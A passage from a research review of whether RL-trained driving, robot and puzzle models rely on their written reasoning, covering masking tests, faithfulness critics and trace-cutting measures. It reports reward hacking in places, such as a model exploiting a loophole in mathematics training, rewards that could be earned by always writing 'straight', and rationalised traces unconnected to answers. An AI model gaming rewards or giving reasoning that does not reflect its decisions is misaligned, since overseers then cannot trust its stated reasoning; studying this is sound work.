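Better internal features may explain the improvement, even if the model doesn't use the trace during movement. Kim and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could distinguish similar moments of a task using only the model's internal features. With features from a newer Qwen model, the classifier's accuracy was 43.2% after SFT and 69.8% after RL. Lu and colleagues similarly found that writing about movement during training improves the features the arm later uses. Running the same RL without the reasoning would show whether the writing was necessary or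 whether practice at predicting movements was enough.

*VLA-Thinker* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reward as DeepThinkVLA, combining success and format, and also trains the model with SFT on machine-written traces followed by GRPO. Its traces differ in that the model can zoom in on part of the image partway through its reasoning, then continue writing or move. It succeeded in 97.5% of attempts on LIBERO, 6.5 points more than OpenVLA-OFT, the model it was built on.

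That figure combines the effects of the new traces, the zoom tool and RL, so it does not show how much each contributed. But a trace that asks for a close-up is more likely to be useful than one that only describes what the model has already seen. The close-up may show a detail, such as the exact edge of a handle, that was too small to make out in the first image. If the arm's success depends on that detail, outcome reward can reinforce asking for the close-up, as it did the true sentence about the dirty apple. To check this, one could withhold the close-up after the model asks for it, both before and after RL.

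## Driving models: whether better trajectories come with better reasoning

Unlike DeepThinkVLA, some driving models are rewarded during training when the path they plan matches their written reasoning. This makes the path and the reasoning agree more often, but agreement can increase even if the path doesn't depend on the reasoning.

### Better paths with the same explanation

Driving models usually plan the next few seconds as a list of positions. Researchers score the plan by its average displacement error (ADE), the average distance between the planned positions and the positions a human driver took in a recorded drive. If a plan is 1 metre off for the first three seconds and 3 metres off for the next three, its ADE is 2 metres. A safe plan can still score badly if the human chose another safe option, such as passing a parked van instead of waiting behind it.

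Foutter and colleagues used this measure to compare two versions of Alpamayo 1.5, a 10-billion-parameter driving model, one after SFT and one after RL. For each of 200 scenes, one annotator looked at the camera image and both explanations, then judged whether the explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then recorded which version had the lower error, separately for sideways position and for distance along the road.

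The RL version improved sideways position most reliably when the annotator preferred its explanation. But it also often did better when the two explanations were equally poor, and even when the annotator preferred the SFT version's. For distance along the road, it improved about as much whether or not the explanations fitted the scene, as long as the two explanations were similar. The SFT version did better only where the explanations differed and neither fitted the scene.

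Splitting 200 scenes into six categories leaves about 33 in each. That gives a win rate a margin of error of about 17 points, so 60% can't be distinguished from 50%. One person's judgement is also a weak basis for deciding whether a description fits a scene. When four people made this judgement for 100 traces later in the same paper, one of them agreed with the other three far less than they agreed with each other. The study shows that better paths sometimes come without better explanations, but not how often.

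It also doesn't show that the model ignores its explanations. If the explanation stays the same while the path improves, the change must be in p(*a* | *x*, *z*), and the model may have learned to carry out the same plan more precisely. A masking test on both versions would help settle this.

In *Reward Design for Reinforcement-Learning Fine-Tuning of Navigation Policies*, a Stanford course report, Wang ran a masking test on a smaller driving model after SFT, comparing its errors with and without the reasoning trace. On the 336 scenes where the model wrote all 24 positions in both conditions, the errors were almost identical, at 6.840 and 6.841 metres. The overall errors were 6.33 metres with the trace and 4.31 without, but these are not comparable, because without a trace the model often stopped early and was scored only on the nearer, easier positions. An average difference near zero could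 hide scenes where the trace helped and others where it hurt. Still, the traces were short and mainly served to select a standard manoeuvre, so they had little to contribute to exact positions.

Wang also tried rewarding the model for how much its trace reduced the error. This did no better than rewarding accuracy directly (6.10 against 6.08 metres). But training was so brief that the model barely changed in either case, and Wang calls the result inconclusive.

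### How NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1

The published training method for the Alpamayo models also rewards the reasoning, so the Alpamayo comparison doesn't isolate the effect of outcome RL. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a model that writes a short explanation, then uses it and the camera images to generate a path.

For SFT, NVIDIA built a dataset of 700,000 video segments with causal explanations. Each explanation gives a driving decision from a fixed list, such as yielding or changing lanes, and the things in the scene that caused it. The causes must be visible in the two seconds before the decision, so an explanation can't include something the driver had not yet seen. People labelled about a tenth of the data, and models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest.

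*Alpamayo-R1* warns that a model trained this way may memorise common reasoning patterns, mention objects that aren't there, or contradict its own path. RL therefore uses three rewards:

- A large reasoning model compares the explanation with the reference explanation and gives it a score from 0 to 5.
- A program converts the planned path into basic movements, such as gentle braking or steering left, and works out the intended movement from the text. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 otherwise.
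- A score for the path itself penalises distance from the human's path, collisions and jerky motion.

The table shows the results for a 0.5-billion-parameter version.

| Training | ADE | Reasoning score | Agreement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| RL, reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| RL, reasoning and agreement | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
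| RL, reasoning, agreement and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

With the reasoning reward alone, the explanations scored much higher, but they agreed with the paths less often and the paths became slightly less accurate. This result fits the bypass hypothesis better, because if the path depended strongly on the explanation, better explanations should have led to better paths.

Adding the agreement reward raised agreement from 0.53 to 0.85 and reduced the error to 1.92 metres. Since the paths improved, the model was not just rewording its explanations to suit them. The two rewards can together improve the paths because the reference explanation describes what the human driver went on to do. The reasoning reward moves the text towards the human's decision, and the agreement reward moves the path towards the text. But the model could satisfy both rewards either by basing the path on its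 explanation or by making one internal decision that determines both. Training also optimised the reasoning and agreement scores, so the error and the close encounters are better evidence of improvement.

The paper's main driving gains come from a different comparison of models fine-tuned with and without explanations. On difficult scenes, explanations reduced the error of the best of six planned paths from 0.994 to 0.868 metres. In 75 simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11% of cases with explanations, down from 17% without. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, which is within the reported margin of error. These gains show that training with explanations helps, but, as with TacitVLA, the model may not need to use them.

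### Why agreement is not enough

To analyse what agreement can establish, Foutter and colleagues divide a driving decision into a chain. The model looks at the image, describes the scene, justifies a course of action, names a manoeuvre and plans a path. In their strictest definition of faithfulness, each step depends only on the one before it:

image → scene → justification → manoeuvre → path

If someone changes the manoeuvre from "keep lane" to "turn right", the path must turn right, whatever the image shows. Testing this requires editing the model's text while the model runs, which the researchers consider impractical as a training objective. They instead check whether each of the four neighbouring pairs in the chain agrees, and whether the justification agrees with the path. This last check is meant to catch cases where the path matches a vague manoeuvre label but not the reasons given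 for it.

They prove that a faithful model passes all five checks if the judge is perfect. Their argument is that each step is generated from the previous one, so its content can be traced back to that step. But a model can also pass all five checks without being faithful. Suppose a model brakes because its vision system has detected a pedestrian, and separately writes, "A pedestrian is crossing, so I will yield." Every pair agrees, but the model would have braked without writing anything.

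The first half of the proof implicitly assumes that a step caused by the previous one also agrees with it in meaning. A badly trained model might always turn left after writing "turn right". Its path would depend entirely on the text but still fail the check. Causation therefore requires agreement only if the model uses words in their ordinary sense.

A practical driving model also shouldn't satisfy the strict chain. "Follow the car ahead" doesn't specify where the road bends, so the model must use the image again to plan 24 positions. The image can then affect the path without going through the text.

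### The Pinocchio critic

Foutter and colleagues turned the five checks into a reward by training a critic, which they call Pinocchio:

1. They collected 40,000 driving records, each with a trace and a path. A quarter had machine-written explanations of human driving, and a quarter were an SFT model's own outputs. In another quarter they swapped one part with another scene's, and in the last they had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro insert a contradiction.
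2. Gemini judged every pair in each record, using the camera image, an overhead plot of the path and a speed chart. On 100 test records, it agreed with the majority of four people on 87% to 95% of judgements, depending on the pair.
3. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reproduce these verdicts one pair at a time. It reached a balanced accuracy of 87% on records it had not seen.
4. They used GRPO to train a driving model on about 100,000 scenes, with this critic supplying part of the reward.

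The reward for each attempt is

reward = −ADE + sum of log *P*(consistent) over the five pairs + format

Because of the logarithm, one bad pair can outweigh four good ones. If the critic gives all five pairs a probability of 0.95, the sum is about −0.26. If one of them drops to 0.05, the sum is −3.20. The contradiction lowers the reward as much as 2.9 metres of average error would, so training strongly favours removing it.

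They compared this reward with others, starting from the same SFT model. The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes in Germany, after training on data from the United States.

| Reward during RL | ADE | All checks passed | Scene fits image | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Accuracy of the path | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
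| Judge comparing the output with the expert's | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Own trace makes the path more probable | 5.55 m | 25.0% | 45.7% | 38.0% |
| Path less probable after a swapped trace | 4.20 m | 43.9% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

The headline improvements of 4% and 18% are Pinocchio's gains, in percentage points, over the judge and accuracy rewards. Pinocchio's paths were about 4% less accurate than those of the model rewarded for accuracy alone.

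That accuracy-only model is the closest here to pure outcome RL, and it passed all the checks far more often than the SFT model even though it wasn't rewarded for agreement. The dependence hypothesis would predict this, but better paths could also explain it. The SFT model's paths were on average 6 metres off, and a more sensible path is more likely to match a sensible description, even if the model produces the two separately. The scene descriptions barely improved, which suggests that RL mostly corrected the paths.

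Two of the rewards target dependence more directly than Pinocchio does. The first favours traces that make the model more confident in its own path. The second favours paths that become less probable when the researchers replace the trace with one for a different manoeuvre. The first left agreement slightly below the SFT level, and the second did no better than rewarding accuracy. A model can earn the first reward by writing anything that makes its path predictable, including a bad reason for a bad path. A reward for dependence therefore doesn't guarantee agreement either. The paper does not report how much the path depended on the trace after any of these runs.

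Some of Pinocchio's gain may also come from the driving model learning to write justifications that Gemini rates highly, since Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and scored the final results. Gemini's instructions also count a justification as consistent with the path if it is vague and makes no specific claim about movement, so a model could pass more checks by making fewer specific claims. The paper doesn't report whether the justifications became vaguer, which would be easy to check by counting claims about speed and direction before and after RL.

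### Adding a hazard to the scene

Foutter and colleagues also tested whether the models react to changes in the scene. They took 66 German scenes and used Gemini to add a hazard to each, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a fallen cyclist. Gemini then compared each model's output before and after the edit. It scored whether the text identified the hazard and described how to react, whether the path changed appropriately, and whether the text and path were consistent with each other and with the hazard. The table shows how many scenes received full marks, calculated from the published percentages.

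| Model | Text responds | Path responds | Both fit together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio reward | 12 | 21 | 5 |
| Judge reward | 6 | 14 | 3 |
| Accuracy reward | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 | 10 | 3 |

The reported 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo 1.5 is the difference between five scenes and three, which could easily be chance. The difference in paths is larger, at 21 scenes against 10, but the two models also differ in size and training. The difference in paths is smaller, at 21 against 16, when the comparison is with the accuracy-rewarded model, which started from the same SFT checkpoint.

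The individual scores are evidence against the idea that Pinocchio made the path depend on the text. The path earned full marks in 21 scenes and the text in 12, so in at least nine scenes the car reacted properly although the text did not fully identify the hazard or the right reaction. Some of those texts may have mentioned the hazard vaguely, but the simplest explanation is that the model detected it in the image when planning its path.

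Foutter and colleagues describe the edited scenes as a direct test of causality. Painting a cyclist into the image shows whether the model responds to cyclists, but the change can affect the text and the path separately. Testing whether the text affects the path would mean keeping the image fixed and editing the text, as Trinh and colleagues did with the robot arm.

### Rewarding agreement by itself

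In *WorkDrive*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept only the reward for agreement. Their 8-billion-parameter model drives through roadworks, where cones and barriers replace the usual lane markings. It writes its reasoning, picks one of five steering labels (straight, left, right, sharp left or sharp right) and then plots a path on the image. A program calculates the path's average curvature. The model earns 1 if the curvature matches the label, 0.5 if the direction is right but the sharpness is wrong, and 0 in all other cases and whenever the format is wrong.

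| Training | ADE | Collisions | Label agrees with path |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on paths only | 12.10 pixels | 14.66% | – |
| SFT with reasoning | 11.87 pixels | 12.34% | – |
| SFT with reasoning and label | 11.01 pixels | 11.49% | 80.2% |
| The same, then RL on agreement | 10.68 pixels | 7.03% | 100.0% |

The perfect agreement is unimpressive by itself, because most of the mismatches after SFT paired a straight path with a "left" or "right" label, and the model could fix those by changing the label. It could even earn the full reward by always writing "straight" and driving straight. The fall in collisions is more interesting, because the reward contained no information about obstacles or the correct path. Collisions may have fallen because the label and the path are two imperfect guesses at the same manoeuvre, so making them agree removes some mistakes in both.

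Other causes are possible, because SFT adjusted only a small set of added weights while RL adjusted the whole model, and there was no comparison run with a different reward. The program also reads only the label, not the reasoning. Jiang and colleagues did not measure the quality of the reasoning after RL or test whether it affects the label. The experiment is evidence that rewarding agreement can improve driving, but the reasoning before the label could still be a memorised rationale.

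### Holding the text fixed

In *Alpamayo-R1* and WorkDrive, RL can change both the text and the path, so the model can adjust its text to match its actions. In *From Reasoning to Action*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) prevented this in a model for robot arms. The model's traces are lists of numbers that specify how far the gripper should move and turn, whether it should open or close, and where it should end up in the camera image.

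After SFT, they froze the part that writes the trace and the part that turns random noise into movements. RL trained only a small network that chooses the starting noise. For each situation, it proposes eight movements. One reward measures how closely a movement matches the one stated in the trace. The other uses a detector to measure how far the gripper is from the stated position in the model's predicted image of the result. They call this consequence-grounded alignment.

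The average gap between stated and actual movement fell from 0.401 to 0.171 centimetres, and agreement on the gripper's state rose from 69.8% to 91.8%. Success rose from 47.5% to 51.8% on one set of simulated tasks and from 73.5% to 75.5% on another. The improvement in agreement must have come from the movements, because RL couldn't alter the text. But the traces used in RL came from demonstrations, so matching the trace also meant matching the demonstrated movement, and the gain in success may come from more accurate imitation.

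A further experiment tested dependence on the trace by changing it. When the arm wrote a wrong trace, an outside model, GPT-5.6 Sol, replaced it with a corrected one. The table shows success on two tasks.

| | Insert flower | Chemistry tube |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, own traces | 24% | 22% |
| SFT, corrected traces | 52% | 40% |
| After RL, own traces | 26% | 30% |
| After RL, corrected traces | 66% | 52% |

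Correcting the trace raised success by 18 to 40 points, which is strong evidence that the arm's actions depend on the trace. They already depended on it after SFT. Corrections helped more after RL, by an extra 12 points on one task and 4 on the other, as the dependence hypothesis predicts. But if each figure comes from 50 attempts, as in the main tests, the margin of error on these extra gains is about 25 points. The trace is also nearly a movement command, so the result may not carry over to a trace that gives reasons in words.

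*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) matches a robot's movements to its written plan without further training. The robot writes a plan and proposes several sequences of movements. A simulator predicts the result of each, and a second model picks the one that best fits the plan. Because the second model uses the plan to choose, the plan affects what the robot does even if it would have had no effect on the robot's own network. This improved success on familiar tasks by 8%.

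### Giving the same scene several decisions

In *Commit2Drive*, Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) trace the problem to the training data. Each recorded scene comes with one decision and one path, so the model can predict the path from the scene and ignore the decision. They argue that RL doesn't correct this because it mainly rewards the path. Their example is MindDrive, an earlier model trained using RL that rewarded the resulting path. Its stated decision contradicted its path in the vast majority of frames, and changing the decision left the path nearly unchanged. This is close to what the bypass hypothesis predicts.

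They solve this by pairing each scene with several decisions. For a car approaching a junction, a program takes the human driver's route and creates versions in which the car stops, slows down, keeps its speed or accelerates. It discards those that would cause a collision or break a traffic rule. The model then learns to produce a different path for each remaining decision. Since the scene is the same every time, the model can determine which path to produce only from the decision.

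After this training, different decisions led to clearly different movements, and the stated decision disagreed with the path in only 1.8% of frames. Together, these results are better evidence of a working link than agreement alone, and they came from supervised training without RL. But the link covers only the last step, from decision to path. The path depends on the model's choice of one of four speed decisions and a target value, and the model could still make that choice without using the reasons it gives.

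## Forty puzzle tasks: whether the answer depends on the reasoning

A model controlling a car or a robot arm can get the information it needs from the camera image, so it is hard to isolate what its text contributes. With a written puzzle, researchers can stop the trace at any word, ask for an answer and see whether it has changed. Yu and colleagues did this for forty kinds of puzzle, before and after outcome RL. On nearly half of them, the answer depended less on the trace after training.

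The puzzles come from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 tasks that a program can score, such as small sudokus, matrix operations, word sorting and geometry. Yu and colleagues chose tasks that Qwen2.5-3B could already sometimes solve, and trained it with GRPO on 20,000 examples of each task. The model had learned to follow instructions but had not been trained to write a reasoning trace before its answer. It could write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning per puzzle.

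### Causal importance and sufficiency

Causal importance measures how far the probability of the model's answer moves as the trace gets longer. Let *p*ₖ be the probability of the model's eventual answer when the trace stops after *k* tokens, and *p*_T the probability after all *T* tokens. Then

causal importance = (1/*T*) × sum over *k* of JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probabilities are:

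JS(*p*, *q*) = H((*p* + *q*)/2) − (H(*p*) + H(*q*))/2
H(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

It is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and ln 2, or about 0.69, when one is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose two models both give their answer a probability of 0.95 at the end of the trace. The first already gave that answer a probability of 0.90 at every earlier point. Each term in the sum is about 0.005, so its causal importance is also about 0.005. The second gave its answer a probability of 0.05 for the first 80% of the trace, until a calculation raised it to 0.95. Its terms are about 0.49 for that 80% of the tokens and 0 for the rest, so its causal importance is about 0.40.

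Sufficiency measures whether someone could get the answer from the trace alone. With *q* for the question, *t*′ for the trace with the answer deleted, and *v* for the answer that a second model (GPT-4o-mini) gives after reading them,

sufficiency = 1 if *v*(*q*, *t*′) = *v*(*t*′), and 0 otherwise

In one trace, the model solves 91*a* + 101 = 2103 by subtracting 101 to get 91*a* = 2002 and then dividing by 91. Even if the answer, 22, is deleted, a reader can work it out from the trace without seeing the question. A sudoku trace from the same model gives only a plan to deduce the missing numbers so that every row, column and block contains each digit once, so a reader can't solve the puzzle without the grid. A task's score is the share of its traces that pass this test. The scores hardly changed when Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with another model.

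### Before and after outcome RL

After RL, causal importance had fallen on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency had fallen on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Some of the small changes may be noise, but having so many tasks near zero is hard to reconcile with the idea that rewarding success generally makes a model use its reasoning.

Tasks that started with high scores tended to keep them. The correlation between starting and final scores was 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. This fits the earlier dirty-apple calculation, in which outcome reward strengthens an existing link between text and action but does not create one.

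Causal importance and sufficiency both reliably rose on tasks where RL raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell in 63% of the tasks with smaller accuracy gains. Across all forty tasks, gains in accuracy correlated with gains in sufficiency (0.57) but had no clear relation to changes in causal importance.

Causal importance can be low even if the model hadn't settled on an answer at the start. If the probability of its answer rises from 0 to only 0.1 over the whole trace, the divergence between those two values is just 0.036. A model that is still unsure at the end therefore scores almost as low as one that was sure from the beginning.

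The copies that Yu and colleagues trained to answer without a trace help with this problem. The copies that wrote traces did slightly worse than these, by 5.3 points on average, on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, but 18 points better on the other tasks.

This is the study's best evidence because two quite different methods agree. Cutting traces short identified a group of tasks where the text seemed not to matter, and a model that had never written any text did just as well on those tasks. The bypass hypothesis describes this group, but the dependence hypothesis fits the other tasks much better.

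### Matrices and triangles

Two of the tasks illustrate the difference. In the geometry task, the model may have to find a triangle's orthocentre, the point where its three altitudes meet. After RL, its traces worked out slopes, then the equations of two lines, then where the lines cross. Each result feeds into the next, and both measures rose.

The matrix task gives the model a small grid of numbers and a list of operations, such as deleting a column, mirroring the grid or replacing every 8 with a 6. RL improved accuracy on this task, while both measures fell. One trace contains only a statement that the model needs to perform each operation step by step, followed by a repeat of the list. It includes no intermediate grids, so any work the model did on the numbers took place inside the network.

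Yu and colleagues describe this as learning a shortcut. The shortcut may be legitimate, since a person can also mirror a small grid without writing anything down. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses a similar measure to detect cheating. It cuts traces at various points and records how often the early answers still earn the reward. A small Qwen model that had learned to exploit a loophole in its mathematics training could earn the reward early in the trace, while a model trained without the loophole needed the full trace. An early answer therefore shows that the model can do without the rest of its written reasoning, but not whether its shortcut is legitimate.

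### Other models and harder problems

The pattern was stronger in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, where most tasks ended with low scores on both measures. In an appendix example, a geometry trace began with an explanation of what an altitude is before RL, but afterwards contained only an instruction to use the formula for the orthocentre. The text attributes this example to the 3B model, but that contradicts the main results, so it probably comes from the 1.5B model. If so, RL on the same task led the 3B model to write out its calculations and the 1.5B model to stop explaining.

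In Qwen2.5-7B, causal importance still ended near zero on some tasks, but sufficiency generally improved. Traces can therefore become clearer to a reader without having more influence on the model's answer. Llama 3.2 3B, from a different family, also had many low scores. On one logic puzzle, its entire trace after training was "reasoning process here", the placeholder from the instructions, and the reward gave no incentive to write anything else.

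Yu and colleagues also tried a variant of GRPO on five of the tasks, and the uninformative traces stayed much the same.

Results were better on the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. These problems, unlike a small grid of numbers, seem to need intermediate steps.

The example trace they print for this set is less reassuring. The problem asks for the area of the region where *y* ≥ |*x*| and *y* ≤ 3 − |*x*|. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. The trained model describes a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, two of whose corners lie well outside the region. The triangle's area is also 4.5, so the answer earns the full reward. A reader would get the right answer from this trace, and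 the model may well have depended on it, but the reasoning is wrong, and neither measure is designed to detect that.

### A few expert traces first

On some tasks, the model's answers may not have depended on its reasoning because the reasoning was rarely useful. To test this, Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, including the matrix operations, small sudokus and counting the ones in a binary number. They had a stronger model, o3-mini, write solutions as if teaching a student, and ran SFT on 2, 8, 64 or 512 of these traces before the usual RL. The SFT covered only the reasoning, not the answers.

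The table gives approximate scores at the end of RL.

| Expert traces used in SFT | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy stalled at about 30% without SFT and reached roughly 50% to 63% with SFT on the larger sets of traces. A matrix trace from a model given 64 examples starts with the grid 8 5 5 / 7 6 4, reverses each row to get 5 5 8 / 4 6 7, then keeps the last two columns, so a reader can check each line against the one before.

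Two examples probably show the model what kind of text to write, since they can't teach it to solve sudokus. Once a trace contains the half-finished grid, the model can read the next step from it. Attempts with a correct grid succeed more often than attempts without one, so outcome reward can reinforce writing correct grids. In the run without SFT, the model seldom wrote such a grid, so the reward rarely had one to reinforce.

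On these tasks, RL alone produced empty rationales, and imitating a few good traces first made the answers depend on the text. This complicates the view that imitation produces memorised rationales and RL then makes the answers depend on them. As with Lin and colleagues' card-game traces, though, the demonstrations came from a model that already reasoned well. A comparison with SFT on equally long but unhelpful traces would show how much of the effect comes from the content of the examples.

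The result also changes how to read the experiment without traces. Yu and colleagues suggest that models can solve many of these tasks without written reasoning, but 30% accuracy is far from solving them. Written reasoning could help a great deal on the eight tasks, but RL had trained the models to answer without using it.

### Rewarding the two measures

Expert traces are not always available, so Yu and colleagues also tried adding each measure to the reward:

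reward = correctness + *α* × sufficiency
reward = correctness + *β* × causal importance

To save computation, the researchers estimated causal importance from ten cuts per trace instead of one at every token. Weights of 1 worked best. Both measures rose, and rewarding either one generally raised the other too.

Accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome reward alone, even though the answer now depended more on the reasoning text. Yu and colleagues explain that the extra rewards, unlike expert traces, contain no information about how to solve the task. There may be another reason. Under the formula for causal importance, a model can raise its score by becoming less certain early in the trace as well as by becoming more certain at the end, so it could earn the reward by writing out a calculation it already did internally.

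A model can earn the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its trace, because the second model can then solve the puzzle from the copy and will give the same answer with or without the original question. To check for this, Yu and colleagues scored the traces again after also removing any paraphrase of the question. The gains remained, so copying doesn't account for all of them.

The published traces vary in quality. On the matrix task, models trained with either extra reward wrote out the grid after each operation. On a hexadecimal arithmetic problem, the model trained for sufficiency added two large positive numbers and gave a small negative answer. The model trained for causal importance was asked for the fewest swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. It filled two lists with apparently arbitrary numbers and answered 557. An answer can depend heavily on a trace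 like this, because the model would not have reached 557 any other way.

Another language model judged that both rewards made concrete steps and explicit calculations more common, but it didn't check whether the calculations were right. Checking that still seems to require an expert trace or a reliable judge of each step.

### Reasoning that supports the answer before RL

If outcome RL builds on whatever link already exists between a model's reasoning and its answers, the quality of that reasoning before RL should predict how well the training works. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* tested a version of this idea by training models on very little data or with unreliable rewards. It measures "faithfulness" by having a judge model assess whether the written steps support the final answer, even if that answer is wrong. This doesn't show whether the answer depends on the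 steps.

One experiment trained models on only eight mathematics problems. Llama 3.2 3B came close to its highest training reward after 55 updates, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302. At those stages, Llama's score on a separate set of 500 problems had risen by 10.8 points and Qwen's by 29.7. Llama, the faster of the two, had apparently memorised more and learned less that it could apply to other problems.

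Llama's attempts were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety didn't explain this. The judge did find a difference, in that many of Llama's correct answers followed steps that did not support them. A model can do well on eight repeated problems by learning the eight answers, in which case the text before each answer hardly matters.

The researchers also replaced some of the correct answers in a larger training set with wrong ones. Llama earned its training reward about as quickly with mostly wrong answers as with the original ones, which meant learning answers that valid reasoning would not produce. The Qwen models kept improving on new mathematics problems with up to 70% of the training answers wrong.

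Faithfulness was a weaker predictor outside mathematics. On science questions, the judge approved most traces from every model, and on graph puzzles the Qwen and Llama models had similar scores. There, the number of different approaches a model used among the traces that supported their answers was the better predictor. The study compared only a handful of models, so it is too early to assume that either measure is a good predictor in general.

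The researchers also tried to improve faithfulness directly by fine-tuning a Llama model on 43,500 mathematics problems, using either full reasoning traces or just the final solutions. Only fine-tuning on full traces let the model learn much when data were scarce. It also made the model's steps more likely to support its answers and slowed the rise of its training reward. Further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text strengthened the effect.

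This supports a causal role for good reasoning before RL, but the full traces also contained about four times as many tokens as the solutions and trained the model to write at length. Better agreement between steps and answers could be a side effect of whatever made RL work.

### Chess moves and chess lines

In the previous study, the models that reasoned badly also generalised badly. In a chess study, performance improved while the reasoning deteriorated. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on chess positions and compared two main kinds of demonstration. "Best Move" examples give a position and the best move, with no reasoning. "Best Line" examples give the best move and the likely replies, four to six moves counting both sides, and end with an estimate of how much the position changes. The larger training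 runs also included smaller amounts of other chess data.

All the models then went through RL. They wrote reasoning before answering, and a chess program scored only the answer. The table shows each measure before and after RL. Move quality is the chosen move's rank among all legal moves, scaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The reasoning score is the average of a judge model's ratings for effectiveness, efficiency and faithfulness, each out of 10.

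| SFT data | Move quality | Moves named in the trace that were legal | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Move | 0.62 → 0.82 | 48% → 83% | 5.0 → 2.2 |
| Best Line | 0.60 → 0.75 | 48% → 88% | 4.9 → 5.1 |
| Best Move, then Best Line | 0.58 → 0.83 | 47% → 90% | 5.1 → 4.8 |

The Best Move model learned to play much better while its reasoning score fell by more than half. One trace discusses moving the king to f2 and vaguely mentions activating the rooks, but ends with a move from b2 to b3 that appears nowhere earlier in the trace. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the model has strong chess ability but is poor at putting it into words, so it may be rationalising a move it has already chosen.

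That is close to a pure example of the bypass hypothesis, and the demonstrations help explain it. SFT on single moves trains a direct link from the position to the move, which RL can then improve while the text becomes less connected to the move. Oddly, far more of the moves named in the text were legal, so individual statements can become more accurate even while the argument as a whole has less and less to do with the answer.

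It is less clear why the Best Line data helped. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that it teaches the model how a game unfolds, which the model can then express in its reasoning. But these examples give the best move before the replies, so they don't train the model to work out a line and then choose a move. They may just have got the model used to writing about future moves.

The advantage also depended on the amount of training. In nine smaller experiments, with a quarter of the SFT data and half the RL problems, the average reasoning score fell every time. With Best Line data alone, it dropped from 4.2 to 2.4, nearly as much as with Best Move data. Therefore, only the two larger runs that used multi-move demonstrations support the claim that such demonstrations protect reasoning.

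The faithfulness ratings are usable but rough, with a correlation of 0.68 with one human expert's scores and 0.43 with another's. Dionisopoulos and colleagues didn't shorten or remove the traces, so the agreement between the Best Line model's text and its move does not establish that the text affected the move.

### What cutting a trace can miss

Causal importance is an average over the whole trace, so it depends on what the model writes after reaching its answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, applied a similar test to three larger reasoning models with 14 to 26 billion parameters. They kept only traces that clearly raised the model's confidence in its answer. In most of these traces, one sentence produced most of the rise, often well before the end of the trace. One model typically settled on its answer after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and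 another after 43% to 68%.

The answer depended much more on the text before that sentence than on the text after it. When Scalena and colleagues changed a fifth of the numbers in the earlier text, the model gave its original answer 61% of the time. When they did the same to the later text, it gave that answer 95% of the time. Much of the later text was doubts and re-checking that left the answer unchanged.

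Suppose such a model raises the probability of its answer from 0.05 to 0.95 after 15% of its trace. The causal importance is then 0.15 × 0.49, or about 0.07, which would put the task among the 18 that scored below 0.1. Yet without that first 15%, the model would have given its answer a probability of only 0.05. This is probably a smaller problem for the forty puzzles, where the low-scoring traces were often just a sentence or two, but it makes scores hard to compare between models whose traces differ in length.

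*Drop the Act* (2026) separates three easily confused properties of a trace: it may stop once the answer is recoverable, its steps may logically imply the answer, and its steps may have caused the model's internal computation. Cutting the trace tests the first directly. It also shows whether the preceding text affects the answer, but not whether the model used that text as a reader would, so the example of the triangle with the right area would pass.

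Damaging a trace instead of cutting it has a different weakness, because a capable model may detect and correct the damage. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, inserted wrong steps, invented facts and random characters into the traces of nine models and let the models continue. The models usually still reached the right answer, often after expressing doubt and sometimes after writing more than twice as much. An unchanged answer may therefore mean either that the model did not use the damaged text or that it used the text and corrected the errors. Larger models recovered more often, so this kind of test becomes harder to interpret as models improve.

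The forty-task results come from models with at most 7 billion parameters, each trained on one narrow kind of puzzle. Developers usually train large models on many tasks at once, and a habit of writing out steps could carry over from tasks that need it to tasks that don't. Model size may also matter, since sufficiency improved at 7 billion parameters, but Yu and colleagues chose the tasks to suit the 3B model, and the 7B model already did well on many of them before training.

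## Mathematics benchmarks: recalled answers and random rewards

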